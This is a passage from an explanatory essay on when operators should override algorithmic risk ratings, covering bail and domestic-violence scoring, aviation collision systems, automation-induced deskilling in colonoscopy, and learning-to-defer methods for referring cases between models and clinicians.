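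Facts that the data omit are therefore common, at least for some magistrates. The study does not show whether these facts are decisive, because it compared decisions with each other and not with what the defendants did later. Many of the facts could have little bearing on what a defendant does. The magistrates did not agree about what was important, since two of them reached the same ruling on similar cases only about 55% of the time.

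Developers can also add some missing facts to the model. Recht points out that language models can now process detailed health records, whereas in 1986 Meehl noted that computers could barely recognise printed characters. If the same exception keeps appearing in the files, developers can add it as a variable, and it is no longer a reason to override the model.

### How to make overrides rare

An arrangement that favors the model needs some obstacle to operators overriding it whenever they have doubts. The mildest is to require a written reason. Writing one takes time, which discourages overrides based on vague unease, and it creates the record that Meehl's check requires. The form should distinguish "the data are wrong" from "the data are right, but this case is different", because the two need different remedies.

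A second signature can help more, if the second person actually evaluates each request. In the earlier example, an operator's 30 good and 45 bad overrides raised the errors from 100 to 115. If her supervisor approves 80% of the good overrides and 30% of the bad ones, or about 24 good and 14 bad, the errors fall to about 90. If the supervisor approves every override, the errors stay at 115.

An organisation can also cap overrides at, say, 5% of cases, so that operators save them for the clearest exceptions. But nobody knows the right number in advance. If the unexplained decisions in Harris County were all justified exceptions, a 5% cap would not affect the magistrate whose rate was 2%, but it would block most of those made by the magistrate whose rate was 33%.

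The strictest design is automatic action, where the system carries out its own decision unless someone stops it in time. This makes most sense when waiting for a person would be dangerous, as it can be in an aircraft.

### Authority in the cockpit

Aviation is a hard test for this view because pilots are highly trained, can see much of the situation for themselves and may die if they are wrong. Engineers wrote the rules of the systems below by hand, so these cases are not direct evidence about learned models.

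On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo jet were on crossing courses at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. The one controller working at the Zurich centre told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, the airliner's collision-avoidance system gave a spoken instruction to climb, while the cargo jet's system gave one to descend. The Russian crew obeyed the controller and the cargo crew obeyed their system, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

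The rules at the time were inconsistent about which instruction took priority. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air travel, then explicitly gave priority to the model. Pilots should follow the system even if a controller says otherwise, with one narrow exception for cases where doing so would endanger the aircraft.

The rule is easy to defend because the systems on the two aircraft coordinate by radio and give the pilots opposite instructions, so a pilot who disobeys can make the other's correct manoeuvre fatal. A judge who overrides a rating in a bail case doesn't turn another judge's good decision into a bad one, and judges usually have more than a few seconds to decide. Überlingen is therefore evidence for strict obedience where several parties must act together at once, but it is little guide to a single decision that can wait an hour.

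The F-16's automatic ground-collision system goes further and takes control from the pilot, but only when an alert pilot would already have pulled up. Letting a learned model act automatically might be justified in the same way, within limits that exclude nearly all the cases where a competent person would want to decide. Nobody has found such clear limits for risk ratings.

The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, false readings triggered it repeatedly. The pilots could counter each push, but MCAS pushed again a few seconds later. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing had not described MCAS in the manual that the Lion Air pilots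 used. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had experienced the same fault on the same aircraft, cut the power to the motor that MCAS was driving, and landed safely.

Boeing's redesign compares the two sensors and keeps MCAS off if they disagree. It also limits MCAS to one push each time the sensors show a high nose and leaves the pilots enough control to counter it.

These changes apply to risk ratings better than anything else in the aviation cases. A wrong entry for one of VioGén's 58 answers has much the same effect as a faulty sensor, and data errors were among the causes of the unexplained decisions in Harris County. A police force can therefore make it hard for officers to override a rating on judgement and still let them correct a wrong answer at once and rerun the model. But it should log the corrections, or officers may adjust the answers until they get the rating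 they want.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

Selective labels also make it hard to test the claim that models predict better than experts. In the bail example from *The Selective Labels Problem*, when a judge detains a defendant, the court never learns whether he would have returned for trial.

A model can look better than it is when outcomes are known only for the defendants a judge released. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records, and a judge notices something worrying about 40 of them at the hearing and jails them. Of the 60 she releases, 6 fail to return. A model trained on those 60 outcomes predicts a 10% risk for all 100, and the judge appears to have jailed 40 people needlessly. If 20 of the 40 would have failed to return, the true rate for all 100 is 26%.

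Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, found a partial solution in New York City's bail courts. Cases there reach judges roughly at random, and some judges release many more people than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The researchers can see how all 90 behaved. They let an algorithm choose the ten riskiest to jail, then compare the remaining 80 with the 80 the strict judge released. Because the two judges began with similar defendants, the comparison requires no guesses about how the people the lenient judge jailed would have behaved.

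For broader simulations, the researchers had to guess how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. They estimated this from similar defendants whom other judges had released. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, they tried a range of assumptions about facts only the judge could see.

In these simulations the algorithm could reduce crime, here mostly failure to appear in court, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. The judges tended to release high-risk people whose current charge was minor and to be too strict with low-risk people whose charge was serious. Even a model that only predicted the judges' own decisions did better than the judges. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that judges treat noise as information.

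Later work has narrowed the result. *Man and machine*, the 2026 review of AI in judicial decisions, describes Rambachan's 2024 reanalysis of the same data, which made weaker assumptions about what judges want. At least 20% of the judges made systematic prediction mistakes, and replacing their decisions where those mistakes occurred was an improvement. Replacing every decision was better or worse depending on how one weighs crime against jail. *Man and machine* also covers a 2025 analysis by Ben-Michael and colleagues of Dane County's courts, in which the Public Safety Assessment made more errors than judges working alone and was harsher than necessary. A court therefore can't rely on the general record of statistical rules and needs evidence that its own model beats its own judges.

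Statisticians cannot always repair the data afterwards either. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) explains that standard corrections often fail even when the experts have no hidden information. If judges always jail a certain kind of defendant, there are no released ones to learn from. The paper proposes using the experts' decisions where they consistently agree. This may fill the gap sensibly, but it relies on human judgement in the very cases where the model has no evidence of its own.

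Letting the model prevail could make the problem worse. Kleinberg and colleagues could test their algorithm only because judges differed in leniency, and that variation largely disappears if a court binds all its judges to one model. Meehl's check also works only when judges override the model to release people, because a court can't observe how the people they jailed would have behaved if released. A court could recover some of this information by randomising decisions close to the threshold, but this would be unfair in the same way as the Spanish lottery.

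### Predicting the wrong thing

Even an excellent prediction may be about the wrong outcome. Many risk tools predict rearrest, which depends on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. *Man and machine* recommends more confidence in results about missed court dates, which courts can record without relying on police activity. A judge sentencing an offender must also consider punishment and deterrence. Departing from a risk rating for those reasons isn't a prediction error, and a cap on overrides would stop her from doing her job. This problem is smaller in the New York study because it covers bail decisions, where the law limits judges mainly to considering how the defendant is likely to behave if released.

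Medicine has a similar difficulty. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) argues that researchers usually treat prediction as an end in itself instead of as a guide to treatment. In the paper's simplest case, a doctor should choose treatment B if the patient's probability of illness is at or above a threshold *t*, and treatment A otherwise. The threshold depends on how good or bad each result would be for that patient. Suppose a model gives two patients an 8% probability of illness. If *t* is 5% for a robust patient and 12% for a frail one, the doctor should choose B for the robust patient and A for the frail one, although she accepts the model's prediction for both.

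Defenders of the model can reply that this is a reason to separate the two questions, so that the model determines the probability and the hospital or the patient determines the threshold. This seems right, and it makes the view more modest, because people would then defer to the model only on the probability and not on what to do. The separation is also easier to arrange for medical treatments than for criminal sentences, where people disagree about what the sentence is for.

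### Changed conditions

A model also depends on new cases resembling the old ones. If a city starts sending defendants text messages to remind them of their court dates, a model trained on earlier defendants will overestimate how many fail to appear. Recht observes that technology companies constantly retrain their models to prevent this kind of decay, while some medical risk scores stay the same for decades even though they become ineffective within years.

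The usual reply is that experts become outdated too, and that a hospital can test and retrain a model more easily than it can a profession. Recht adds that when the future is completely unlike the past, neither an expert's prediction nor a formula's has much basis. These are good reasons not to simply return to human judgement. But partial changes are more common than complete ones, and a judge who knows about the text messages can allow for them long before anyone has enough new records to retrain the model.

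Strict limits on overrides make such changes harder to notice. Recht warns that people who routinely defer to mechanical rules can lose their expertise, so they may no longer recognise when the rule has gone wrong. A cap also hides disagreement, because under a 5% limit the override rate stays at 5% whether judges wanted to change 6% of the ratings or 30%. A court that uses a cap should therefore let judges record every rating they wanted to change, even when the cap prevented it, and review the model when that number rises.

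## The case for leaving the decision to a human

A cap on overrides makes sense if the only question is who predicts better. People who want the judge, doctor or police officer to keep the decision sometimes claim that the human predicts better. But they also have two reasons that don't depend on prediction, and refuting one of the three may not refute the others.

### Information, values and a hearing

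The information argument is that the operator has facts the model lacks. A Spanish officer might notice that a woman keeps glancing at the door, where her partner's brother is waiting, while she answers "no" to every question about threats. The points scale records only her answers. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists better judgement of single or unusual cases among the hopes people place in human oversight.

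This is a claim about accuracy, so it fails if the officer's changes to the ratings are wrong more often than right. As in the broken-leg example, the claim is strongest when the relevant facts are too rare and varied to add to the model and can be seen only in person.

According to the values argument, a prediction doesn't settle what to do. Suppose a model correctly gives a defendant a 30% chance of missing his court date. One judge thinks a missed date is twice as bad as jailing someone until trial, so she jails people only when the risk is above 50%. Another thinks it is five times as bad, so he jails people when the risk is above 20%. The first judge would release the defendant and the second would jail him, though both accept the prediction and neither has made a factual mistake. Even if the defendant were certain to miss the date, that wouldn't show that jailing him was justified.

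Values also affect what a model is built to predict. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) gives the example of systems that turn need into a predicted cost. A hospital that ranks patients this way has decided what counts as need before any doctor sees the ranking.

The values argument can fail when a legitimate authority has already made the choice. A legislature could set the threshold for jail, and judges would then have good reason to follow it. The magistrates in Harris County often ruled differently on similar cases, and a defendant's liberty shouldn't depend on the values of whichever magistrate hears the case. So the argument shows that people must choose the values, but not that the operator must choose them again in every case. The argument for the operator's discretion is strongest where lawmakers didn't foresee a conflict or deliberately left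 it to her, as they often do in sentencing.

According to the hearing argument, an institution owes the affected person someone who can listen to her reasons and change the result. Ji complains that work on human oversight usually focuses on the professional who uses the system. For Ji, the central question is whether the person subject to the decision can still understand, question and reshape it. Some systems offer *recourse*, which means telling people what they could change to get a different result. Ji objects that recourse usually takes the goal as given. A defendant may learn that a fixed address would lower his score, but he can't argue that the court shouldn't count homelessness against him.

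A more accurate model doesn't answer the complaint that someone was denied a hearing. A court that convicts a guilty man without a trial wrongs him even though the verdict is right. But the argument for a hearing fails if the listener can't change the decision, and it doesn't apply when there is no time to listen, as when an F-16's automatic system rescued its unconscious pilot. A right to appeal may also be enough, and that requires a human only when someone uses it.

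A harder objection is that a chatbot could take in the defendant's reasons and revise his rating. Anyone who still wants a person to decide must argue that the defendant deserves to be heard by someone accountable for the decision, not just by a process that responds to what he says. This seems right when the penalty is jail, but much less so when it is a parking fine.

So only the information argument depends on the operator being more accurate than the model. If a model had all of the officer's information and made fewer mistakes than any officer, that argument would fail, but the other two would still hold. A hearing would carry a greater risk of error, though, because an officer who accepted a bad reason would probably be replacing a correct rating with a wrong one.

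### What an overseer needs

All three arguments assume that the operator can really decide, which the Polish job advisers whose managers discouraged changes often could not. Sterz and colleagues take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and derive four conditions that a person must meet to do it effectively:

- *Causal power*: she can change the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work gives her only a "pseudo-option", and so does an office that ignores her changes.
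- *Epistemic access*: she knows enough about the case, the system and the effects of stepping in. Her knowledge needn't be perfect.
- *Self-control*: she can choose an action and carry it out. Exhaustion can prevent this, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
- *Fitting intentions*: she wants to reduce the risk. Someone who oversees university admissions and marks down applicants because of their race has the other three conditions, and does harm with them.

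Several of these four conditions depend on time. A few seconds may not be enough to understand a warning or, in extreme cases, even to press the button. All four conditions are matters of degree, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each a given job requires.

The conditions show a drawback of requiring written reasons for overrides, which defenders of the model recommend. Having to explain her decisions may make an operator more attentive. But if she has to file a report after every override and suspects she can't justify one well, she may accept a rating she believes is wrong.

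Losing power may also affect how much people feel they know. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on oversight that involved a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to the crash than those with one. This was their own impression, so it doesn't show that they knew less.

### Meaningful human control

Sterz and colleagues assess the person, while the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven assess the whole arrangement of people and machines. Their paper, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), grew out of the debate about autonomous weapons and sets two conditions.

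*Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. One test is whether the result would change if those reasons or facts changed. *Tracing* requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

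Neither condition requires a human to approve each decision. The F-16's collision-avoidance system arguably meets both, even though the pilot may be unconscious when it acts. It responds to the pilot's reasons, which are to avoid hitting the ground and otherwise to fly without interference, and its engineers understood what they were building.

Suppose a reviewer has 30 seconds for each case and sees only the score. She can change the rating, so she has causal power, provided that nobody routinely reverses her changes. She may also have good intentions. Her self-control is doubtful because she handles 120 cases an hour and they all look alike.

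She lacks epistemic access because, among cases with the same score, she can't tell the wrong ratings from the right ones, so she is equally likely to override either. This makes *d* equal to *f* in the rule for when overrides help. If there are two possible answers, her overrides then reduce errors only when more than half of the ratings at that score are wrong. If the model is wrong that often, the police should stop using it.

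The arrangement also fails to track some important reasons. Suppose a woman tells the officer at the desk that her partner has just discovered her new address. The form has no question about this, so the rating stays the same and the reviewer never learns of it. Because the reviewer doesn't understand the model, responsibility traces to its developers and to the manager who allowed 30 seconds, rather than to her. The tracing condition may be met if they understood what they were doing, but the reviewer contributes nothing to it.

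None of the three arguments supports keeping her in this role. She has no extra information, she can't weigh values that a score doesn't show, and she never meets the person concerned.

Checking every score faster won't help. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier looking for points that the AI had wrongly awarded, or making sure that borderline cases were fair. The study was small and measured opinions instead of errors caught, but checking selectively also leaves more time for each case. In the hour that the reviewer spends on 120 scores, she could read six files for ten minutes each, though it would be difficult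 to choose which six.

### The ironies of automation

Even a reviewer with ten minutes and the whole file may not be able to do the job, because automation has changed which skills she practises. This is probably the most serious problem with relying on human oversight. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the argument about industrial plants and aircraft in "Ironies of Automation" (1983).

Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. She therefore gets the hardest problems, often in an emergency, and no longer does the routine work that used to prepare her for them. Between emergencies she monitors a system that rarely fails, and people are bad at monitoring for long periods. A more reliable system makes both problems worse because she steps in less often. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may require the greatest investment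 in training.

She also noticed that the problem can stay hidden for a generation. The first operators of an automated plant can still use the skill they gained by running it by hand, which their successors never had.

Sterz and colleagues mention the irony that many institutions buy AI systems because people make too many mistakes, and then appoint the same people to catch the systems' mistakes.

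### What happened to experienced doctors

Colonoscopy is a good place to test Bainbridge's argument because it has an accepted measure of doctors' skill, the *adenoma detection rate*. This is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. AI systems can help by marking suspected growths on the screen.

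Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI in colonoscopies in late 2021. After that, the AI switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The team compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after, excluding the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

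The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 unaided examinations (28.4%) before they started using the AI, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the team adjusted for the patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and were less focused without it.

The lower detection rate may have another cause. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Different patients or busier doctors could have lowered the detection rate, and the team had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

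The examinations with AI add to this doubt. Their detection rate was 25.3%, also below the doctors' 28.4% before they had any AI, although the difference could be due to chance. Either the doctors had become so much worse that the AI only partly made up for it, or something else had reduced detection both with and without AI. The number of advanced adenomas, which matter most, hardly changed per examination.

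When other doctors wrote to the journal, members of the Polish team replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of skill loss.

Later work has mostly failed to confirm it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

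| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last, but the study was too small to rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a drop to about 23%, nearly as large as the drop in Poland.

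The two studies also measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that skill may dip while doctors use AI and recover after they stop. Even a temporary dip would matter, because a hospital needs its doctors to cope on the day the AI fails.

A Japanese study measured how well doctors performed without AI during a period when they also continued to use it. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), the study covered 53 doctors and 4,712 examinations over three years. Without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates kept improving, and the others showed no significant change. However, the study took place at a single centre, and *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a largely favourable editorial, notes that the team included developers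 of the AI system. Over three years, doctors could also have improved for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill from using AI.

A letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), offers a more worrying interpretation of the same data. Doctors working without AI found significantly more large adenomas and detected invasive cancers at more than twice the rate. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. The patients in the two groups had similar recorded characteristics, but the researchers did not assign them at random, so this explanation too is only a hypothesis.

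None of these studies tests Bainbridge's warning about the next generation. The Polish doctors averaged more than 27 years of experience and had learned to find adenomas unaided. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who trained with AI had better results later, but their study included only six doctors. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a review of five trials, identifies the priority question for research as how doctors perform without AI after training with it.

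### Keeping operators in practice

Loss of skill could weaken the information argument most. A judge who has become worse at predicting who will miss court can still weigh punishment against mercy, although she needs some expertise to recognise a good reason when a defendant offers one.

The usual reply to Bainbridge is that organisations can schedule practice. She herself suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or use a simulator where that was impractical. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose regular periods of work or simulation with the AI off. They also want hospitals to measure separately how doctors perform with and without AI. They argue that doctors can reasonably practise some tasks less and direct their attention elsewhere, as long as they keep the skills needed when the AI fails.

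This reply is sound, but the Polish results suggest that unaided cases may not be enough. The doctors there still did nearly half of their examinations without AI after it arrived. If the drop was a real loss of skill, it happened despite far more unaided work than most hospitals would schedule. Practice probably has to include feedback so that doctors learn what they missed, for example on recorded examinations in which experts have marked every growth.

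Having doctors work without the AI can also harm patients. If the Norwegian figures are right, experienced doctors would do just as well without it, but inexperienced doctors would find polyps in about eight fewer of every 100 patients they examine. Inexperienced doctors also have the most need to learn to work alone, but recordings and simulators are a better way for them to start than unaided work on patients.

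Police and courts can avoid most of this drawback, because their decisions rarely depend on what someone notices in a few seconds. An officer can rate a woman's risk from the interview and the file before the software shows its rating. The officer then gets practice on real cases, and the woman still benefits from the model. The force also gets a record of what the officer would have decided alone, which it needs to judge whether the officer's overrides improve decisions.

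## The case for dividing decisions by confidence

A police force that records what its officers would have decided alone can compare their decisions with the model's on each kind of case. It might find that the officers do better when a woman has just left her partner, and that the model does better when she has a long police file. On the fourth view, each case should then go to whichever is more likely to be right about it.

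The view applies to questions that have a right answer, such as whether a scan shows cancer. So its supporters can accept both the values argument and the hearing argument and still want each prediction to come from the better predictor.

### When to refer a case

The idea comes from machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) gave separate weights to such a machine's errors, correct readings and rejections (cases where it declines to answer). He published a general model in 1970, in a paper that *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* calls pioneering. In the simplest version, the penalty for a rejection is always a fraction *c* of the penalty for an error, and the machine should answer only if its confidence is at least 1 − *c*.

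When the rejected case goes to a person, its cost has two parts, because her time costs something and she may also be wrong. Suppose an error costs 100, a review costs 2, and the reviewer errs in 5% of the cases she receives. If the model is right with probability *p*, the expected costs are:

model decides: 100 × (1 − *p*)

reviewer decides: 2 + 100 × 0.05 = 7

Referral costs less than letting the model decide when 100 × (1 − *p*) is more than 7, so the model should refer every case in which its confidence is below 93%. If the reviewer is wrong in 10% of cases, a referral costs 12 and the threshold falls to 88%. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) gives the cost of a referral in the same form, as a weight on the expert's errors plus a fixed amount.

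The reviewer's error rate has to be measured on the cases referred to her, which are probably harder than average. A reviewer who errs in 5% of all cases might err in 20% of the referred ones. A referral then costs 22, and the model's confidence threshold should be 78%. A hospital that used her overall error rate would send her many cases that the model would handle better.

The rule needs two thresholds when one kind of error is worse than the other. Suppose we assign a loss of 100 to missing a high-risk woman, 10 to protecting a low-risk woman unnecessarily, and an average of 4 to a referral, including the reviewer's mistakes. If the model gives a woman a probability *q* of being high-risk, the expected loss is 100*q* for rating her low and 10(1 − *q*) for rating her high. The model should therefore rate her low if *q* is below 4%, rate her high if *q* is above 60%, and refer everything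 in between. At 90% confidence that a woman is low-risk, the model should still refer her case, but at 65% confidence that she is high-risk, it should rate her high without a referral.

### Learning to defer

These examples use a single error rate for the reviewer, but people are better at some cases than at others. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, imagine a model that is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment. Chow's rule would send these cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should answer despite its low confidence.

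*Learning to defer* is their method for dealing with this. It trains the model and the referral rule together to reduce the errors of the whole system. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the simplest version of what the training should minimise as

system error = P(the model keeps the case and is wrong) + P(the model refers the case and the person is wrong)

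Every case counts once, under whoever decided it. The best possible rule refers a case to the person when they are at least as likely as the model to be right about it.

A computer can't easily minimise this quantity directly, so Mozannar and Sontag treat referral as one more possible answer. A program that sorts pictures into ten categories gets an eleventh output for referring the picture to a person. In training, the program is rewarded for the correct category, and also for the eleventh output if the person classified that picture correctly. In use, it refers a picture when the eleventh output scores highest.

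Engineers could instead train the model by itself, train a second program to predict when the person is right, and compare the two. But this also fits the model to cases it will never decide. If a doctor is perfect on one group of patients and poor on another, a simple model trained alone on both groups may do badly on each. A model trained with the referral rule can fit only the second group. On artificial data with this structure, joint training was 6.4 percentage points more accurate on average.

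Joint training has a larger advantage over separate training when there is less data. In one test, the simulated person could recognize five of the ten categories of photographs. With 2,000 training photographs, joint training reached 70.1% accuracy and separate training reached 62.3%. With the full training set, the gap averaged about one percentage point across simulated people of varying skill.

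Madras and colleagues also used a simulated decision-maker when they tested their method on the records of American defendants. They made this decision-maker unreliable on younger defendants, and so less accurate overall than the model. The combined system still did better than either alone because it learned to refer more of the older defendants to the decision-maker. However, the simulated decision-maker knew whether each defendant had gone on to commit a violent crime, which no judge can know. The result shows that the method can use a person's advantage where there is one, but not that judges have one.

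Learning to defer also requires both the person's decision and the right answer for each training case. In bail cases, the right answer is often missing because courts can't observe what detained defendants would have done if released, which is known as the selective labels problem. Cancer screening is a better place to start because hospitals can follow up the people they send home.

### Tests on medical images

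*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a system developed mainly at Google. CoDoC is a small add-on program that receives only the diagnostic AI's confidence score for each image. It doesn't retrain the AI, because regulations and manufacturers' rights often prevent hospitals from changing it.

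To set up CoDoC, a hospital collects past cases with the AI's score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis. CoDoC estimates how often the AI and the clinicians are right at each score, and refers cases to the clinicians at the scores where they do better. Because cancers are rare, it smooths these estimates across neighbouring scores. The UK data for this step contained 12,169 cases but only 243 cancers.

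A simpler method is to search for the cut-off scores that would have worked best in the past. Leibig and colleagues simulated this kind of referral on past mammograms in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (2022). Dvijotham and colleagues accept that the method can work, but point out that many cut-offs may fit a small set of cancers equally well and then perform differently on new patients.

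The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women screened at two English centres, 414 of whom had a confirmed breast cancer within 39 months. In Britain, two readers examine every mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements.

| Who decides | Cancers flagged | Women without cancer cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Two readers, with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC with two readers, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
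| CoDoC with two readers, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC with one reader, set to reduce false alarms | 64.4% | 96.5% |

The fourth row is the most impressive. For every 10,000 women screened, CoDoC would have recalled about 80 fewer women without cancer than the two readers did, while flagging about as many cancers and needing roughly a third of the readings. (The abstract says that false alarms fell by 25%, but the rates in the table imply about 20%.)

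The other settings involve a trade-off. The setting in the third row would have flagged about 5 more cancers per 10,000 women but raised about 100 more false alarms. The one in the last row needs only 0.15 readings per woman, and the paper calls its accuracy superior to that of two readers, but it would have missed about 5 more cancers per 10,000. The paper treats differences like these as acceptable because its statistical test allowed a loss of up to five percentage points, which is generous when two readers wrongly recall only 3.9% of women without cancer.

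CoDoC also had mixed results with five commercial systems that look for tuberculosis in chest X-rays. It reduced false alarms by 5–15% with three of them. With the other two, no referral rule based on the confidence score could have helped significantly. Referral works only if the score picks out cases where clinicians do better than the AI, and a hospital can't assume that its own system's score does this.

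All these results come from past records, in which readers examined every mammogram as part of their normal work, so the results don't show how well people would read if they received only the referred cases. Google DeepMind (2023) describes the medical settings as hypothetical, although screening trials have since tested other ways of sharing the work.

More recently, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, let a model decide a case alone, refer it to a doctor without comment, or refer it with advice. They report that this did better than ordinary learning to defer, the AI alone, or people with or without AI guidance. The third option makes sense because a model's advice may still help the doctor when the model is too uncertain to decide alone.

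Another option is to ask for more information. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) tests whether medical language models can distinguish cases that need another fact about the patient from cases that need a doctor. The distinction matters because a doctor with the same incomplete file may do no better than the model. However, the cases were synthetic, and the paper had no clinically validated way to judge whether a referral was appropriate.

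The second decision-maker can also be another model. In *L2D-Clinical* (2026), a specialised model for medical text passed 16.8% of cases to a general-purpose one, which raised the F1 score from 0.887 to 0.980. Experts validated the reference answers for one set of hospital records, but those answers came partly from agreement between language models. This may have favoured referral to a language model.

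Where nobody knows the true diagnosis, a hospital can try to predict when clinicians will disagree with the AI. Disagreement is easy to record, but it doesn't show who was right. *AI clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction* (2023) used data from a chest X-ray system in actual use, where the average disagreement rate between clinicians and the AI was 6.5%. The expected reduction in clinicians' workload was only 4.8%.

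### The confidence boost

The boost described earlier added ten points to the favoured source's confidence. Multiplying that source's odds by a constant works better, because this can never raise its confidence above 100%. The odds are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong, so 75% confidence means odds of 3 and 80% means odds of 4.

Suppose the model rates a woman's risk as high with 75% confidence, the baseline rates it as low with 80% confidence, and the police double the model's odds. The model's odds rise from 3 to 6, equivalent to about 86% confidence. This exceeds the baseline's odds of 4, so the woman gets a high rating even though the model is less likely to be right than the baseline.

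Only one of the two ratings can be correct. If both sources are well calibrated and their mistakes are independent, the chance that only the model is right is 0.75 × 0.20 = 15%, and the chance that only the baseline is right is 0.25 × 0.80 = 20%. In 35 disagreements like this one, the model would be right about 15 times and the baseline about 20, so the boost causes about five extra errors.

Those errors can be justified when one kind of error does more harm than the other. In the same 35 cases, always following the baseline would miss 15 women in danger, while always following the model would give 20 women protection they don't need. If a missed danger is twice as harmful as unnecessary protection, the baseline's errors count as 30 and the model's as 20, so the police should follow the model. In general, the right multiplier is the harm of a missed danger divided by the harm of unnecessary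 protection.

But if one kind of error does more harm than the other, that is a reason to boost the answer "high", whichever source gives it. It can't justify boosting the model every time. When the model says "low" and the baseline says "high", the police should double the baseline's odds instead.

Boosting one source is justified if its reported confidence is known to be too low. Suppose the model has been right about 86% of the time when it reported 75%, and its odds are similarly too low at other levels. Doubling the odds then only corrects the error. Once someone recalibrates the model, the police should remove the boost, or they will correct the same error twice.

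In *Bridging the Gap in Hybrid Decision-Making Systems*, Mazzoni, Pellungrini and Guidotti (2024) propose an adjustment that updates itself. Their system weights the support for the person's answer and for the model's answer by each one's record, with recent cases counting more. They had not yet tested it. The system also treats the person's final decision as correct, so her record is measured against her own decisions.

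Boosting one source's confidence only hides a preference for that source, unless some errors are more harmful than others or the source is known to understate its confidence. If the police multiplied the model's odds by 20, the baseline would need more than 98% confidence to beat a model with 75%. That arrangement prefers the model, and telling officers that the more confident source decides would be misleading. A preference can also be hidden in training, since Mozannar and Sontag's method has a setting that encourages or discourages referral.

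The remedy is to make the boost visible. Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering*, recommends keeping decision thresholds outside the model and recording which ones applied to each decision. If the police did the same with a boost, they could find every case where the boost changed the result and, when the outcome is known, check whether it helped.

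### Showing people inflated confidence

A boost changes which answer a rule selects but leaves the original confidence figures visible to everyone. Some researchers have instead changed the figures that people see. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) used thousands of interactions to train a program that predicts how people will respond to advice. They then altered the AI's displayed confidence in the way expected to most improve the final decisions.

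In tests on four tasks with hundreds of participants, overstating the AI's confidence could improve people's final answers, even when the original confidence figures were well calibrated. A likely explanation is that people often give good advice too little weight, and the exaggeration makes up for it.

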